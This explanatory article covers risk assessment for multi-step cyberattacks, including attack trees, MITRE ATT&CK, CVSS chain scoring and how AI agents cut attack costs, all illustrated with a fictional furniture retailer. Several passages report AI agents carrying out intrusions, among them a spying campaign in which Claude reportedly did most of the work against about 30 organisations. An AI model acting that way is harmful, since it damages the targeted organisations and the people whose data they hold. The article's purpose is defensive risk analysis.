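# Security risk assessment for multi-step attacks that capable AI tools automate

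## What a security risk assessment does, and what makes an attack multi-step

A security risk assessment is a structured estimate of what harm an attack on a system could do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For example, an online garden furniture retailer with sixty employees might keep a database of 200,000 customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchases on a server at its head office. The database is an asset, something valuable that the retailer does not want lost or copied. An attacker is a person or group who tries to gain access to it. A threat is any event that could do harm through the system, such as the theft of the database. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the event possible, such as missing software updates on the server. A control is a safeguard, such as a second login check or a rule that the sales staff's computers cannot connect to the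 server.

Most of these terms follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies and which private organisations may also use. The guide covers more than attacks, and its sources of threat include careless administrators, failing disks and floods. It also includes vulnerabilities outside the software, in suppliers, working procedures and governance. These vulnerabilities matter for deliberate attacks too, because a helpdesk that resets passwords for anyone who asks gives an attacker as good a way in as a flawed program.

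### Likelihood, severity and the decisions that rest on them

Risk combines likelihood with severity, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose the retailer puts the chance of a database theft in the coming year at 2% and the cost at €3 million. The expected loss is €60,000 a year, which it can compare with the price of a new control. NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine the two. Many use words (from "very low" to "very high") or bands on a scale of 0 to 100. In NIST's view, numbers are better for weighing costs against benefits, but they lose much of their rigour when they rest on unstated guesses. Word scales are easier to explain to a board, though two experts may rate the same risk quite differently. An assessment can also report different kinds of harm separately, so that the retailer can distinguish harm to its customers from its own losses.

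NIST has assessors estimate likelihood in two parts, first the chance that somebody starts the attack within a stated period, and then the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. For deliberate attacks, both estimates typically rest on the attackers' intent, capability and choice of targets. All three can change while the retailer's own systems stay the same. Unlike floods, attackers also respond to defences by waiting, picking a weaker victim, adding resources or switching methods. NIST calls this threat shifting.

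At a firm of sixty people, the assessor may be the IT manager or a hired consultant. In a large organisation, the work involves executives, system owners, auditors, and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with permission. Organisations assess a system before buying it, while building it and for as long as it runs, because NIST regards any assessment as valid only for a limited time. The results inform decisions about whether a system may go live, which controls to pay for, which suppliers to use and which systems may connect to each other. Sometimes the organisation accepts the risk and does nothing. NIST requires no particular method, format or level of detail, and cautions that assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement".

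It warns that traditional assessments usually look at one information system at a time, and so tend to overlook dangers that come from the connections between systems. The retailer could assess its office computers and its database server separately, find both acceptable, and never examine the route an attacker could take from one to the other.

### Steps and chains

On that route, the attacker might first get in by tricking a sales assistant into giving up a password. The assistant's account can open little besides email and the stock list, so the attacker next needs privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system than they first had. With an administrator's rights on one office computer, the attacker then uses lateral movement, going from that machine to others on the same network until they reach the database server. Finally, the attacker has to take the data by copying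 200,000 records out of the building before anyone stops the transfer. Each of these actions is a step, and together they form a chain, a sequence in which every step must succeed for the attack to reach its goal.

NIST describes risks as generally materialising through a series of events, each of which takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities. It recommends writing the series down as a scenario ordered in time, because attackers can't reach some vulnerabilities until they have exploited others. Studying how a set of weaknesses could work together is therefore more useful than studying each alone.

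Copy Fail is a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that became public in 2026. An attacker cannot exploit it remotely on its own, but someone who already has a low-level account on a machine can use it to take full control of that machine. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) argues that this kind of flaw makes the step before it more serious, because a stolen developer's password is no longer a limited nuisance if its holder can become administrator on any unpatched system. Koch wants organisations to rank flaws by "chainability", or how easily a flaw combines with others, as well as by severity.

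### MITRE ATT&CK, the shared vocabulary

Defenders who want to compare chains need common names for the steps, and they usually take them from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. Its two main layers are tactics and techniques, which *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains as the "why" and the "how" of an action. Getting into the network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email is one technique for it. The catalogue grew out of exercises on MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known attackers, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same list of behaviours. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The version for company networks in MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics. Sources from before the spring of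 2026 list 14 tactics, because MITRE later split evading defences into two tactics, hiding from defences and breaking them (*Updates*, April 2026).

In ATT&CK's terms, the furniture retailer's attacker used four tactics: Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. The other eleven tactics cover work that this four-step account leaves out. An attacker may also have to study the target beforehand, prepare tools, run code, keep access after a restart, steal more passwords, map the network, gather the data in one place and stay in contact with the compromised machines, all without being noticed.

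ATT&CK records what people have seen attackers do but assigns no probabilities, so an assessor can use it to name the steps of a chain but needs another source to estimate the chance that the chain succeeds. Strom and colleagues also warn against treating it as a checklist, because covering every technique is unrealistic and an attacker can carry out a single technique in ways that nobody has yet documented.

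### When the chances of two steps may be multiplied

Suppose the retailer's assessor gives attackers in general a 0.1 chance of getting into the office network and a 0.1 chance of defeating the database server's own defences. Multiplying gives a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of doing both, or one attack in a hundred. This is correct only if the two steps are independent, meaning that learning one succeeded does not change the chance that the other will.

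The general rule, for steps A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Here "P(B given A)" is the chance of B among the attackers who have already managed A. The steps are independent if this equals P(B). If 100 of 1,000 attackers get into the office network, an assessor who multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 is assuming that 10 of those 100 go on to defeat the server. But the 100 are not a random sample of the 1,000. They are likely to be more skilled or better equipped, and whatever got them through the first step probably helps with the second. An underlying fact that makes several steps succeed or fail together is called a common cause. In the extreme case, where one stolen password opens both systems, the chance of completing both steps is close to 0.1 rather than 0.01.

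Dependence can also help the defender, for example when a clumsy break-in sets off an alarm and staff disconnect the server. An assessor who estimates the chance of the second step for attackers already inside the network can correctly multiply it by the chance of the first, because that estimate is P(B given A). The mistake is to estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. NIST acknowledges that one event can change the likelihood of another and mentions graph-based methods, such as attack trees, to account for this, but its guide does not give the arithmetic.

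### AI agents and what an attack costs

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts through tools over many steps without instruction at each one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. Koch lists three abilities that an agent adds: using tools (a browser, a program that scans networks, a command line), breaking a goal into parts and changing the plan when something fails, and taking actions that affect real systems. A person carrying out a multi-step attack uses roughly the same abilities.

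Until recently, skilled attackers' time was scarce, which protected firms like the furniture retailer. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the old balance, in which attackers either used expert labour on a few valuable targets or struck thousands of targets with generic tools. The retailer was not valuable enough to attract the first kind of attack and could hope to fend off the second with ordinary precautions. AI agents change this balance through what Koch calls "attack compression", a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an intrusion requires.

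Skill is the hardest of these to measure from outside. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on how worrying its use of AI was, and the user's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The median account had used AI for 16 different ATT&CK techniques, a range that five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded, experienced group. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the score does not measure whether attacks succeeded and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

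The evidence on time and attention (the human supervision an attack needs while it runs) comes from single campaigns. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* recounts a case from Google's researchers in which attackers with AI agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a spying group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points per target. An operator needed only at those points can run many intrusions at once.

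Then there is the price of another attempt, on which Zhuo and colleagues build most of their argument. A profit-seeking attacker gains on average from any attempt where

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt.

If, hypothetically, one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a success brings in €20,000, an attempt is worth €20 on average. No expert will spend a week on that, but an agent that costs €5 to run makes the attack profitable, even though it fails 999 times out of 1,000. The likelihood of a successful attack therefore depends on both how well the retailer would withstand one attack and how many attacks it faces. An assessor who estimates only the first misses the increase in attacks as they become cheaper.

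These savings vary between the steps of an attack. In Guru and colleagues' sample, 560 of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement, though those 54 had clearly higher risk scores than the rest. Koch, writing in May 2026, thought that advanced multi-step attacks still depended on the operator's own access, tools and judgement. But six months later, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (Geller, 2026) reported Google's finding that attackers had gone from prompting models by hand to running groups of autonomous agents through multi-stage intrusions, including in a campaign against aerospace organisations.

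Automation of the whole chain is also easy to miss in a list of techniques. Guru and colleagues gave the spying group of November 2025 the maximum risk score, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, the group used an agent that linked the steps and chose each next step as it went, and the version of ATT&CK current at the time had no entry for that. MITRE has since added techniques that involve AI, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

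### Why data protection law comes in

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, the retailer is the controller of its customers' personal data, which means it decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for keeping them secure. The GDPR requires a controller to choose security measures in proportion to the risk, above all the risk to the people whose data it holds, rather than follow a fixed list. The controller must also be able to show that its choices were proportionate. The assessment is therefore evidence as well as a planning tool. After a breach, a regulator or a court can compare what the retailer judged likely with what it had reason to know at the time.

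## Attack trees: Schneier's safe, and what changes when steps become cheap

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, broken down level by level into the actions that would achieve it. If an assessor prices each action, two short rules give the cost of the cheapest attack on the whole system. Trees can describe chains of steps, though the basic version omits some of their important features. Cheap automation causes more trouble for the prices, which depend on attackers' abilities and can fall even if the system doesn't change.

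### Origins

Attack trees descend from the fault tree, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the fault tree in 1962, according to Boeing, which then applied it to the Minuteman, a US nuclear missile. In 1991, Weiss applied the idea to deliberate attacks with a "threat logic tree" that showed how someone could gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Amoroso described similar "threat trees" in 1994. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) tell this history in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than 30 methods, most of which extend Weiss's threat logic trees.

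Kordy and colleagues trace the name "attack tree" to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, a 1998 paper by Salter, Saydjari, Schneier and Wallner. The US National Security Agency sponsored the working group behind the paper, according to *Attack Tree Origins*, a short history by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, had already applied for a patent on the method in December 1996, and he introduced it to a wide readership in a 1999 magazine article. In *Attack Trees*, a later book chapter published by O'Reilly, he wrote that he had "invented something called an attack tree". The dates fit a more modest account, in which he developed and popularised an idea that others had been working on for years, partly in secret.

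In the 1998 paper's method, assessors start by describing each adversary's resources, access and willingness to take risks, then match these with the system's vulnerabilities. They need to consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit an adversary's resources and objectives. This saves a lot of work, but an attack that is beyond an adversary's means one year may be feasible the next.

### Schneier's safe

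*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a burglar who wants to open a safe. That goal is the root, or top node, of the tree. Below it are four alternatives: picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, or getting the installer to fit the safe badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, the burglar could find it written down or get it from someone who knows it. Getting it from that person could involve a bribe, a threat, blackmail or eavesdropping.

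A node whose children are alternatives is an OR node. Eavesdropping is an AND node, which needs all of its children, because the burglar must both listen to a conversation and get somebody to say the combination during it. The actions with nothing below them are the leaves.

The simplest values for a leaf are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND node only if every child is. In an example from Schneier's patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), the burglar can listen to the conversation but cannot get anyone to say the combination, so eavesdropping is impossible. In the magazine article's version, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing somebody.

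Costs work in much the same way. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since a burglar who is free to choose will choose that one. An AND node takes the sum of its children, since the burglar has to pay for them all. The article shows most of its prices only in diagrams, but the patent lists a price for every leaf of the same tree. The two disagree on one pair, because the patent has the bribe at $60,000 and the threat at $20,000, while the article has them the other way round. With the article's prices for that pair and the patent's for the rest, the burglar has eight possible attacks:

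| Attack on the safe | Cost | Special equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it open | $10,000 | Yes |
| Bribe somebody who knows the combination | $20,000 | No |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 | Yes |
| Threaten somebody who knows the combination | $60,000 | No |
| Eavesdrop (listen, $20,000, AND get somebody to say it, $40,000) | $60,000 | Yes, for listening |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 | No |
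| Blackmail somebody who knows the combination | $100,000 | No |
| Get the installer to fit the safe badly | $100,000 | No |

Costs are calculated from the leaves up. The cheapest way to get the combination from a person is a $20,000 bribe, which is also the cheapest way to learn the combination overall. The root's cost is the lowest among its four children, which is $10,000 for cutting the safe open.

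Schneier suggests that the owner of a safe holding $100,000 may only need to worry about attacks that cost less than that. That rules out blackmail and the dishonest installer, leaving six attacks.

An assessor can also combine several values, such as cost and the need for special equipment. The cheapest attack without special equipment is the bribe, at $20,000. If the owner gives the person who knows the combination a pay rise, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes the threat, at $60,000. The bribe's cost has quadrupled, but the burglar's lowest cost has only tripled, because an OR node lets the burglar switch to the next cheapest alternative. The pay rise does nothing against a burglar with cutting tools, who can still open the safe for $10,000.

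These results depend on who is attacking. Schneier notes that organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students are unlikely to bribe or blackmail anyone. Prices in the tree also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an excerpt from a handbook on Linux servers, gives a tree for stealing a company's customer data and assumes the attacker hires criminals for each task. A skilled attacker could do some of the work personally, in which case hours might be a better measure than dollars. An AI agent changes the calculation again, because the attacker neither hires anyone nor spends many hours.

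### Order, time and retries

Attack trees can represent multi-step attacks, although seven of the eight attacks on the safe consist of a single action. An AND node can have any number of children, which the patent describes as "different parts of a single attack", and each child can have its own tree below it. Schneier's article makes the tree for the safe part of a much larger one about reading a message sent from one computer to another. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modelling, discusses a tree for attacks on elections in which the attacker must gather knowledge, gain insider access and then attack the voting equipment.

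The criticism is fairer when applied to how people use trees. Shostack advises readers to build OR trees and expects most trees to be of that kind. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that draw attack trees. It includes AND nodes but treats each path from the root to a leaf as a complete attack scenario. For the safe, that would give nine scenarios for eight attacks, because listening to a conversation and getting somebody to speak would count separately, though neither is enough to open the safe. The same definition would count a single attack with four required steps as four attacks.

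The basic tree does not record the order of steps, so AND(A, B) and AND(B, A) mean the same thing. Order does not change the total cost, since $20,000 plus $40,000 is $60,000 either way, but it affects time. If an attacker can work on both steps at once, the pair takes as long as the slower step. If B cannot start until A is finished, the pair takes the sum of the two times.

Several researchers had added an ordered node informally before Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave it a precise definition. An attacker achieves the goal of a sequential AND, or SAND, only by completing all its children in the stated order. Their example is a file server with two routes to full control. On one route, the attacker needs two steps, in order, to gain an ordinary user's access, and can then exploit a flaw that gives full control. On the other, the attacker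 exploits two flaws, and either can come first. With letters for the five actions, the tree is

OR( SAND( SAND(a, b), c ), AND(d, e) ).

Jhawar and colleagues define a tree's meaning as the set of attacks it allows, each drawn as a small graph. An OR node pools the attacks of its children. An AND node takes one attack from each child and places them side by side, while a SAND node joins them end to end. The file-server tree therefore stands for exactly two attacks, "a, then b, then c" and "d alongside e". An assessor could simplify the first branch to SAND(a, b, c) without changing its meaning. Older trees also keep their meaning, because two trees without SAND nodes are equivalent under the new definition only if they were equivalent before.

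Calculations on ordered trees can still go wrong when two branches share a step. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021) gives an example in which one branch takes 2 + 3 units of time, another takes 3 + 4, and the attacker must complete both. An earlier method, which works up from the leaves, uses the time of the longer branch, 7. But both branches share the 3-unit step, which has to come between the other two, so the fastest attack takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Shared steps can also make a cost estimate too high. If one stolen password costs $10,000 and serves two branches, adding the branches together counts it twice. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) defines the cheapest attack by adding up the costs of its basic actions, which avoids this error if each action counts once.

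Even with sequential nodes, attack trees can't show an attacker failing at a step and going back with a better idea, because they contain no loops. Kordy and colleagues explain that leaving out loops keeps the calculations manageable. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), however, an agent explored competing hypotheses at each phase of an attack and dropped those that its observations ruled out.

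An assessor can include simple retries in the price of a leaf. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in twenty succeeds, success costs $40,000 on average. This overstates the cost for an attacker who learns from failure, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Learning between steps is harder to include because each leaf has a fixed price, even though a password found during one step may make the next step almost free.

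### A customer database at three sets of prices

Suppose the furniture retailer's assessor draws an attack tree for copying the customer database. The attacker can either bribe an employee for $50,000 or take a technical route that costs $90,000 in total, so the bribe is the cheapest attack. The technical route is a SAND node with four steps: finding a flaw that gives a way in, gaining more rights, moving to the database server and extracting the data. These prices are invented and represent what a competent human attacker would have to spend.

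Suppose attackers start using AI agents. In one scenario, all four steps cost a tenth of what they did before. In the other, three of them do, but finding a flaw still costs $40,000.

| | Original prices | All four steps fall | Finding a flaw stays expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | $40,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain rights | $25,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Move to the database | $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
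| Extract the data | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| **Technical route** | **$90,000** | **$9,000** | **$45,000** |
| Bribe | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In both versions, the technical route becomes cheaper than the bribe. A retailer that had spent its security budget on vetting staff, which was sensible at the original costs, would now be defending the wrong branch of the tree.

In the last column, finding a flaw accounts for $40,000 of the $45,000. It is a bottleneck step, one that stays hard or expensive when the others become easy. Even if the other three steps were free, the attacker would still have to spend $40,000. The retailer gains little by making the cheap steps harder, since doubling the cost of gaining rights adds only $2,500. It would do better to make flaws harder to find, for example by installing updates promptly and exposing less software to the internet. But once the technical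 route costs more than $50,000, an attacker who wants the cheapest option will go back to the bribe, just as the burglar switched from the bribe to the threat.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) judge how much an AI model helps attackers by looking at bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up. They argue that the main risk is AI sharply reducing the time, money or skill these stages require. Finding a previously unknown flaw, for instance, can take an expert months. They analysed more than 12,000 cases of AI use in cyber incidents to help choose seven typical kinds of attack, then used records of real breaches and a study of expert opinion to identify the bottlenecks. They think tests of AI models should concentrate on those stages. They acknowledge that estimates of the time, money and skill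 a stage requires are subjective and depend on the context.

A tool's effect depends on which stage of the attack it automates. At the retailer's original prices, making extraction free would cut the technical route from $90,000 to $85,000, and the bribe would still be the cheapest attack. Making it free to find flaws would cut the technical route to $50,000, the same as the bribe.

Prices also leave out speed. Suppose the four steps take a human team 20, 5, 4 and 1 days. An ordinary AND node, which allows all four to happen at once, would give 20 days, whereas the SAND node gives 30. The last three steps matter most to the retailer because they take place inside its network, where staff can notice them. They take a human team 10 days, but an agent that works ten times as fast needs one. If the retailer's staff usually need three days to detect and remove an intruder, they would stop the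 human team but not the agent. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* gives a similar reason for calculating attack times, which is that a security team wants to compare the fastest viable attack with its own average response time.

### How a tree on file goes out of date

The retailer has the same server, staff and software in all three columns of the table, and only the attackers' tools have changed. An organisation that reviews its tree only after changing its own systems would keep the original prices and still see the bribe as the main danger.

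The root's cost gives little warning that another attack is getting cheaper. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, so the root stays at $50,000 while the technical route falls from $90,000 to $80,000 and then to $60,000. The root's cost starts to fall only when the technical route has lost more than 44% of its original cost. An assessor who also tracks the second-cheapest attack would notice the change much earlier.

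Deleting a branch from an attack tree can do more harm than leaving an outdated price on it. If the assessor had deleted the technical route on the assumption that nobody would spend $90,000 on a furniture shop's customer list, there would be no route left to re-price. Shostack recommends keeping such nodes in the tree and marking them as ruled out. In his patent, Schneier goes further and suggests drawing branches for attacks that are not yet possible, such as replacing a company's backup tapes with altered ones, so that the analysis already covers them if they become feasible.

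### Attacks that cost more than the prize

If a copy of the retailer's database would bring a thief $20,000, Schneier's cut-off would exclude both the bribe and the technical route at the original prices. Even at the bottleneck prices, the thief would have to spend $45,000 to gain $20,000, so the retailer might still feel safe.

This reasoning works only if the thief intends to rob nobody else. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, pointed out that many organisations use the same packaged software, so a thief who finds a flaw in it can profit from robbing all of them. If the flaw in the retailer's system is in such software, the thief pays the $40,000 to find it only once. The other three steps cost $5,000 per victim, and each victim yields $20,000, which leaves $15,000. After three victims the thief has made $45,000, which more than covers the cost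 of finding the flaw.

At the original prices, the thief could not have made a profit from any number of victims. Gaining rights, moving to the database and extracting the data cost $50,000 each time, so the thief would lose $30,000 on every theft. The bottleneck step protected the retailer partly because the other steps were also expensive. When those steps become cheap, it becomes profitable to find one flaw and use it repeatedly.

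The thief's main problem is discovery, since every use of the flaw could reveal it and lead the software's maker to repair it. For a thief who robs one victim after another, Schechter and Smith show that

value of the flaw = expected gain per theft ÷ chance per theft that the flaw is discovered and repaired.

In Schechter and Smith's model, a thief's expected gain per theft is the likely loot minus the likely punishment. If we also subtract the thief's running costs, and punishment is unlikely enough to ignore, the gain in this example is $15,000. If each theft has a 25% chance of revealing the flaw to defenders, the flaw is worth $60,000 to the thief, more than the $40,000 it costs to find. If defenders double that chance to 50%, the value halves to $30,000 and looking for the flaw no longer pays. The retailer can't double the chance alone, because most of the thefts that might reveal the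 flaw happen to other companies. Schechter and Smith therefore encourage organisations to share information about attacks, and argue that those known for sharing it become less attractive targets.

A thief can also attack many victims at once, before anyone can distribute a fix. Schechter and Smith saw three drawbacks to automating theft this way. The program has to identify what is valuable without human guidance, it has to rely on the same assumptions about every victim's defences, and a flood of break-ins is hard to hide. AI agents should reduce the first two drawbacks, because an agent can examine each network and adjust its plan. A flood of break-ins would still be hard to hide, and defenders who share information would have a good chance of noticing it.

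*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) offers a more flexible method than a single cut-off, calculating the most damage an attacker could do on a given budget and the cheapest way to do a given amount of damage. An assessor could keep the budget fixed and see how the damage grows as prices fall. With $10,000, an attacker could not complete either route into the retailer's database at the original prices, but could copy all of it once every step costs a tenth as much. The assessor would still have to allow for other victims when setting the prices. If the thief will probably use a $40,000 flaw on ten companies, the retailer's share is $4,000, and the technical route costs $9,000 even though the bottleneck is no cheaper.

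### Re-pricing the leaves

A good reply to much of this is that somebody only has to update the numbers. Schneier wrote in 1999 that node values "will change over time", partly because attacks become easier, and advised readers to recalculate the tree when they learn something new. The retailer would only have to change four figures in a spreadsheet, and it could keep the old versions to see which way the prices are moving. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) mentions earlier work on such "attack-tree series".

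Attack trees have also become easier to draw. In *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing systems that contain AI agents, a practitioner still builds each tree, starting from a harmful outcome and using public catalogues of attack techniques to work down to specific points of entry. ThreatForest automates this work, assigning each threat to a separate group of agents. The groups work at the same time, so a long list of threats need not take much longer than a short one.

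Reliable cost estimates are harder to get than diagrams. ThreatForest's agents start from information about the system and a threat to it, but the cost of a step depends on the attackers and their tools. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking costs in a way similar to how inflation is measured, by keeping a "basket" of typical attack chains and re-estimating their costs as AI models improve. A company with sixty employees could not do this itself, but it could use published research, including tests of AI agents on simulated networks. If the retailer wanted probabilities as well as costs, it would also have to assume something about how the steps are related, such as that they are independent, as Kordy and colleagues point out.

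Updating the costs in an attack tree doesn't help with an attack missing from the tree. Shostack considers attack trees very hard to create, partly because there is no way to know when one is complete. A tree for the safe might omit pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer, and the owner would then have no reason to buy a safe that could withstand this attack. As a partial remedy, Schneier's patent adds an "unknown attack" leaf below the OR nodes. The assessor gives this leaf a low cost after a brief analysis and a higher one after a long, careful search. Attackers can now have agents search for routes as well, so it seems wise to keep that cost fairly low even after a careful search.

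None of this is much work for the retailer, but it is easy to neglect because the retailer's own systems won't remind anyone to do it. One person needs to be responsible for checking the prices at fixed intervals and whenever there is credible news that a step has become cheaper for attackers.

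## One small network assessed twice: flaw by flaw, and as connected paths

An assessor who draws an attack tree starts from what the attacker wants and works down to single actions. Many organisations instead start with a list of weaknesses that scanners, auditors and staff have reported, rate each one, and repair the worst first. This is quick, but it can underrate weaknesses that do little harm separately and a lot together. Researchers developed attack graphs to catch these combinations by mapping how each foothold lets an attacker gain the next. Rating weaknesses one by one and mapping them as a graph give different answers even for a network of three machines.

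### Three machines and three weaknesses

Suppose three of the furniture retailer's machines handle its online orders. A web server runs the shop, and anyone on the internet can reach it. An internal server runs an order service that accepts connections only from the local network. Delivery firms look up orders through the web server, which forwards their requests to the order service. The database server holds the 200,000 customer records and accepts connections only from the internal server.

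The web server leaks information. When a page fails, the shop software shows the visitor an error report that lists technical settings. In most shops these settings are of little use to anyone, but here they include a maintenance login for the order service.

The order service only needs to read and change orders, but the vendor's installer gives it administrator rights over the whole internal server, so anyone with the maintenance login can take control of that server.

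Finally, the retailer's administrator uses the same password for the internal server and the database server. The internal server stores it for the nightly backups.

### The assessment flaw by flaw

The assessor might begin with STRIDE, a checklist of threats that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be somebody else), tampering (changing data or programs), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (another name for privilege escalation). The assessor draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flow between them, then asks which of the six threats apply to each part.

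Under STRIDE, the leak on the web server is information disclosure, and the order service's rights allow elevation of privilege on the internal server. The reused password exposes the database server to spoofing, because an attacker who learns it can pose as the administrator. STRIDE leads the assessor to all three weaknesses, including one that a scanner would probably miss, but the result is a table of threats arranged by machine. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes threat modelling as identifying attack paths as well as vulnerabilities, threats and countermeasures. An assessor could trace the paths on the STRIDE diagram, but the checklist doesn't require it.

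The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a single software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Software makers and public databases publish "base" scores for the flaws they list. According to *CoSA* (2026), a proposal for scoring flaws with language models, base scores in version 3 combine how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage that would follow. They measure properties that should stay the same over time and across users. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical.

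For a flaw that harms only the component it belongs to, version 3.1 uses these formulas:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The four exploitability factors also have fixed values, which are higher when the attack is easier.

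Anyone on the internet can trigger the leak without a login, but it discloses only a limited amount, so it scores 3.89 + 1.41 = 5.3. Exploiting the order service requires access to the local network and a login with broad privileges on the service, but it gives the attacker full control of it, so it scores 0.90 + 5.87, which rounds up to 6.8. Both flaws are Medium. The scoring involves some judgement, and an assessor who treated the maintenance login as an ordinary account would give the order service 8.0, which is High.

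The flaw in the order service scores fairly low because an attacker needs a login to exploit it. On this network, the web server's error report contains that login. The maker of the order software could not have known this when it scored the flaw for all its customers. The shop software's maker had no way to know either, because the login was in the retailer's own settings.

The password gets no CVSS score because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* covers software vulnerabilities. The retailer's software works correctly when it accepts the password, so the weakness is in how the administrator uses the password.

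A base score also leaves out how likely an attack is. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". To rate that, the assessor might use a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood and severity. Suppose the retailer's matrix has three levels of each and rates high likelihood with low severity, or the reverse, as moderate. The error report would rate moderate because strangers are bound to see one eventually but the settings in it look harmless. Losing control of the internal server would also rate moderate because it would be serious but an outsider seems unlikely to have a maintenance login or the administrator's password.

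| Weakness | STRIDE category | CVSS 3.1 base score | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak | Information disclosure | 5.3 (Medium) | High | Low | Moderate |
| Excessive rights | Elevation of privilege | 6.8 (Medium) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Reused password | Spoofing | None | Low | High | Moderate |

In a busy month, the retailer might put off all three repairs. If it had time for one, it would probably choose the order service, which has the highest score.

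The two low likelihoods are reasonable for attackers in general, but not for attackers who have already completed the previous step. A matrix can represent this if the assessor adds a row for "an outsider copies the customer records through the web shop", which would have a high likelihood and a high severity. But somebody has to notice the chain first, which is harder when a different team looks after each machine or when penetration-test findings stay in separate parts of a company, as they did at the British outsourcing firm Capita.

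### Scoring a chain with CVSS

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), like the guide to version 3.1, includes advice for analysts on "vulnerability chaining", which is not a formal part of the scoring system. An analyst may give a chain a single score by combining the exploitability of its first flaw with the impact of its last, and should list the separate flaws and their scores alongside.

For the leak and the order service, the chained score is 3.89 + 5.87, which rounds up to 9.8, so two Medium flaws form a Critical chain. But the password has no values to put into the formula, so the score covers control of the internal server and not the customer records.

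Only the retailer can calculate this score, because it depends on which flaws are on the same network. Evidence on how many organisations calculate such scores is scarce. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) comes closest, examining why the bodies that register flaws score them differently. Some flaws can be exploited in more than one way, for example by a hard route or an easier one that does different damage. One of these bodies scored such a flaw by its highest-impact scenario, while others may mix features of several scenarios in one score. If specialists handle two routes through a single flaw differently, their scores for chains of flaws are unlikely to be comparable.

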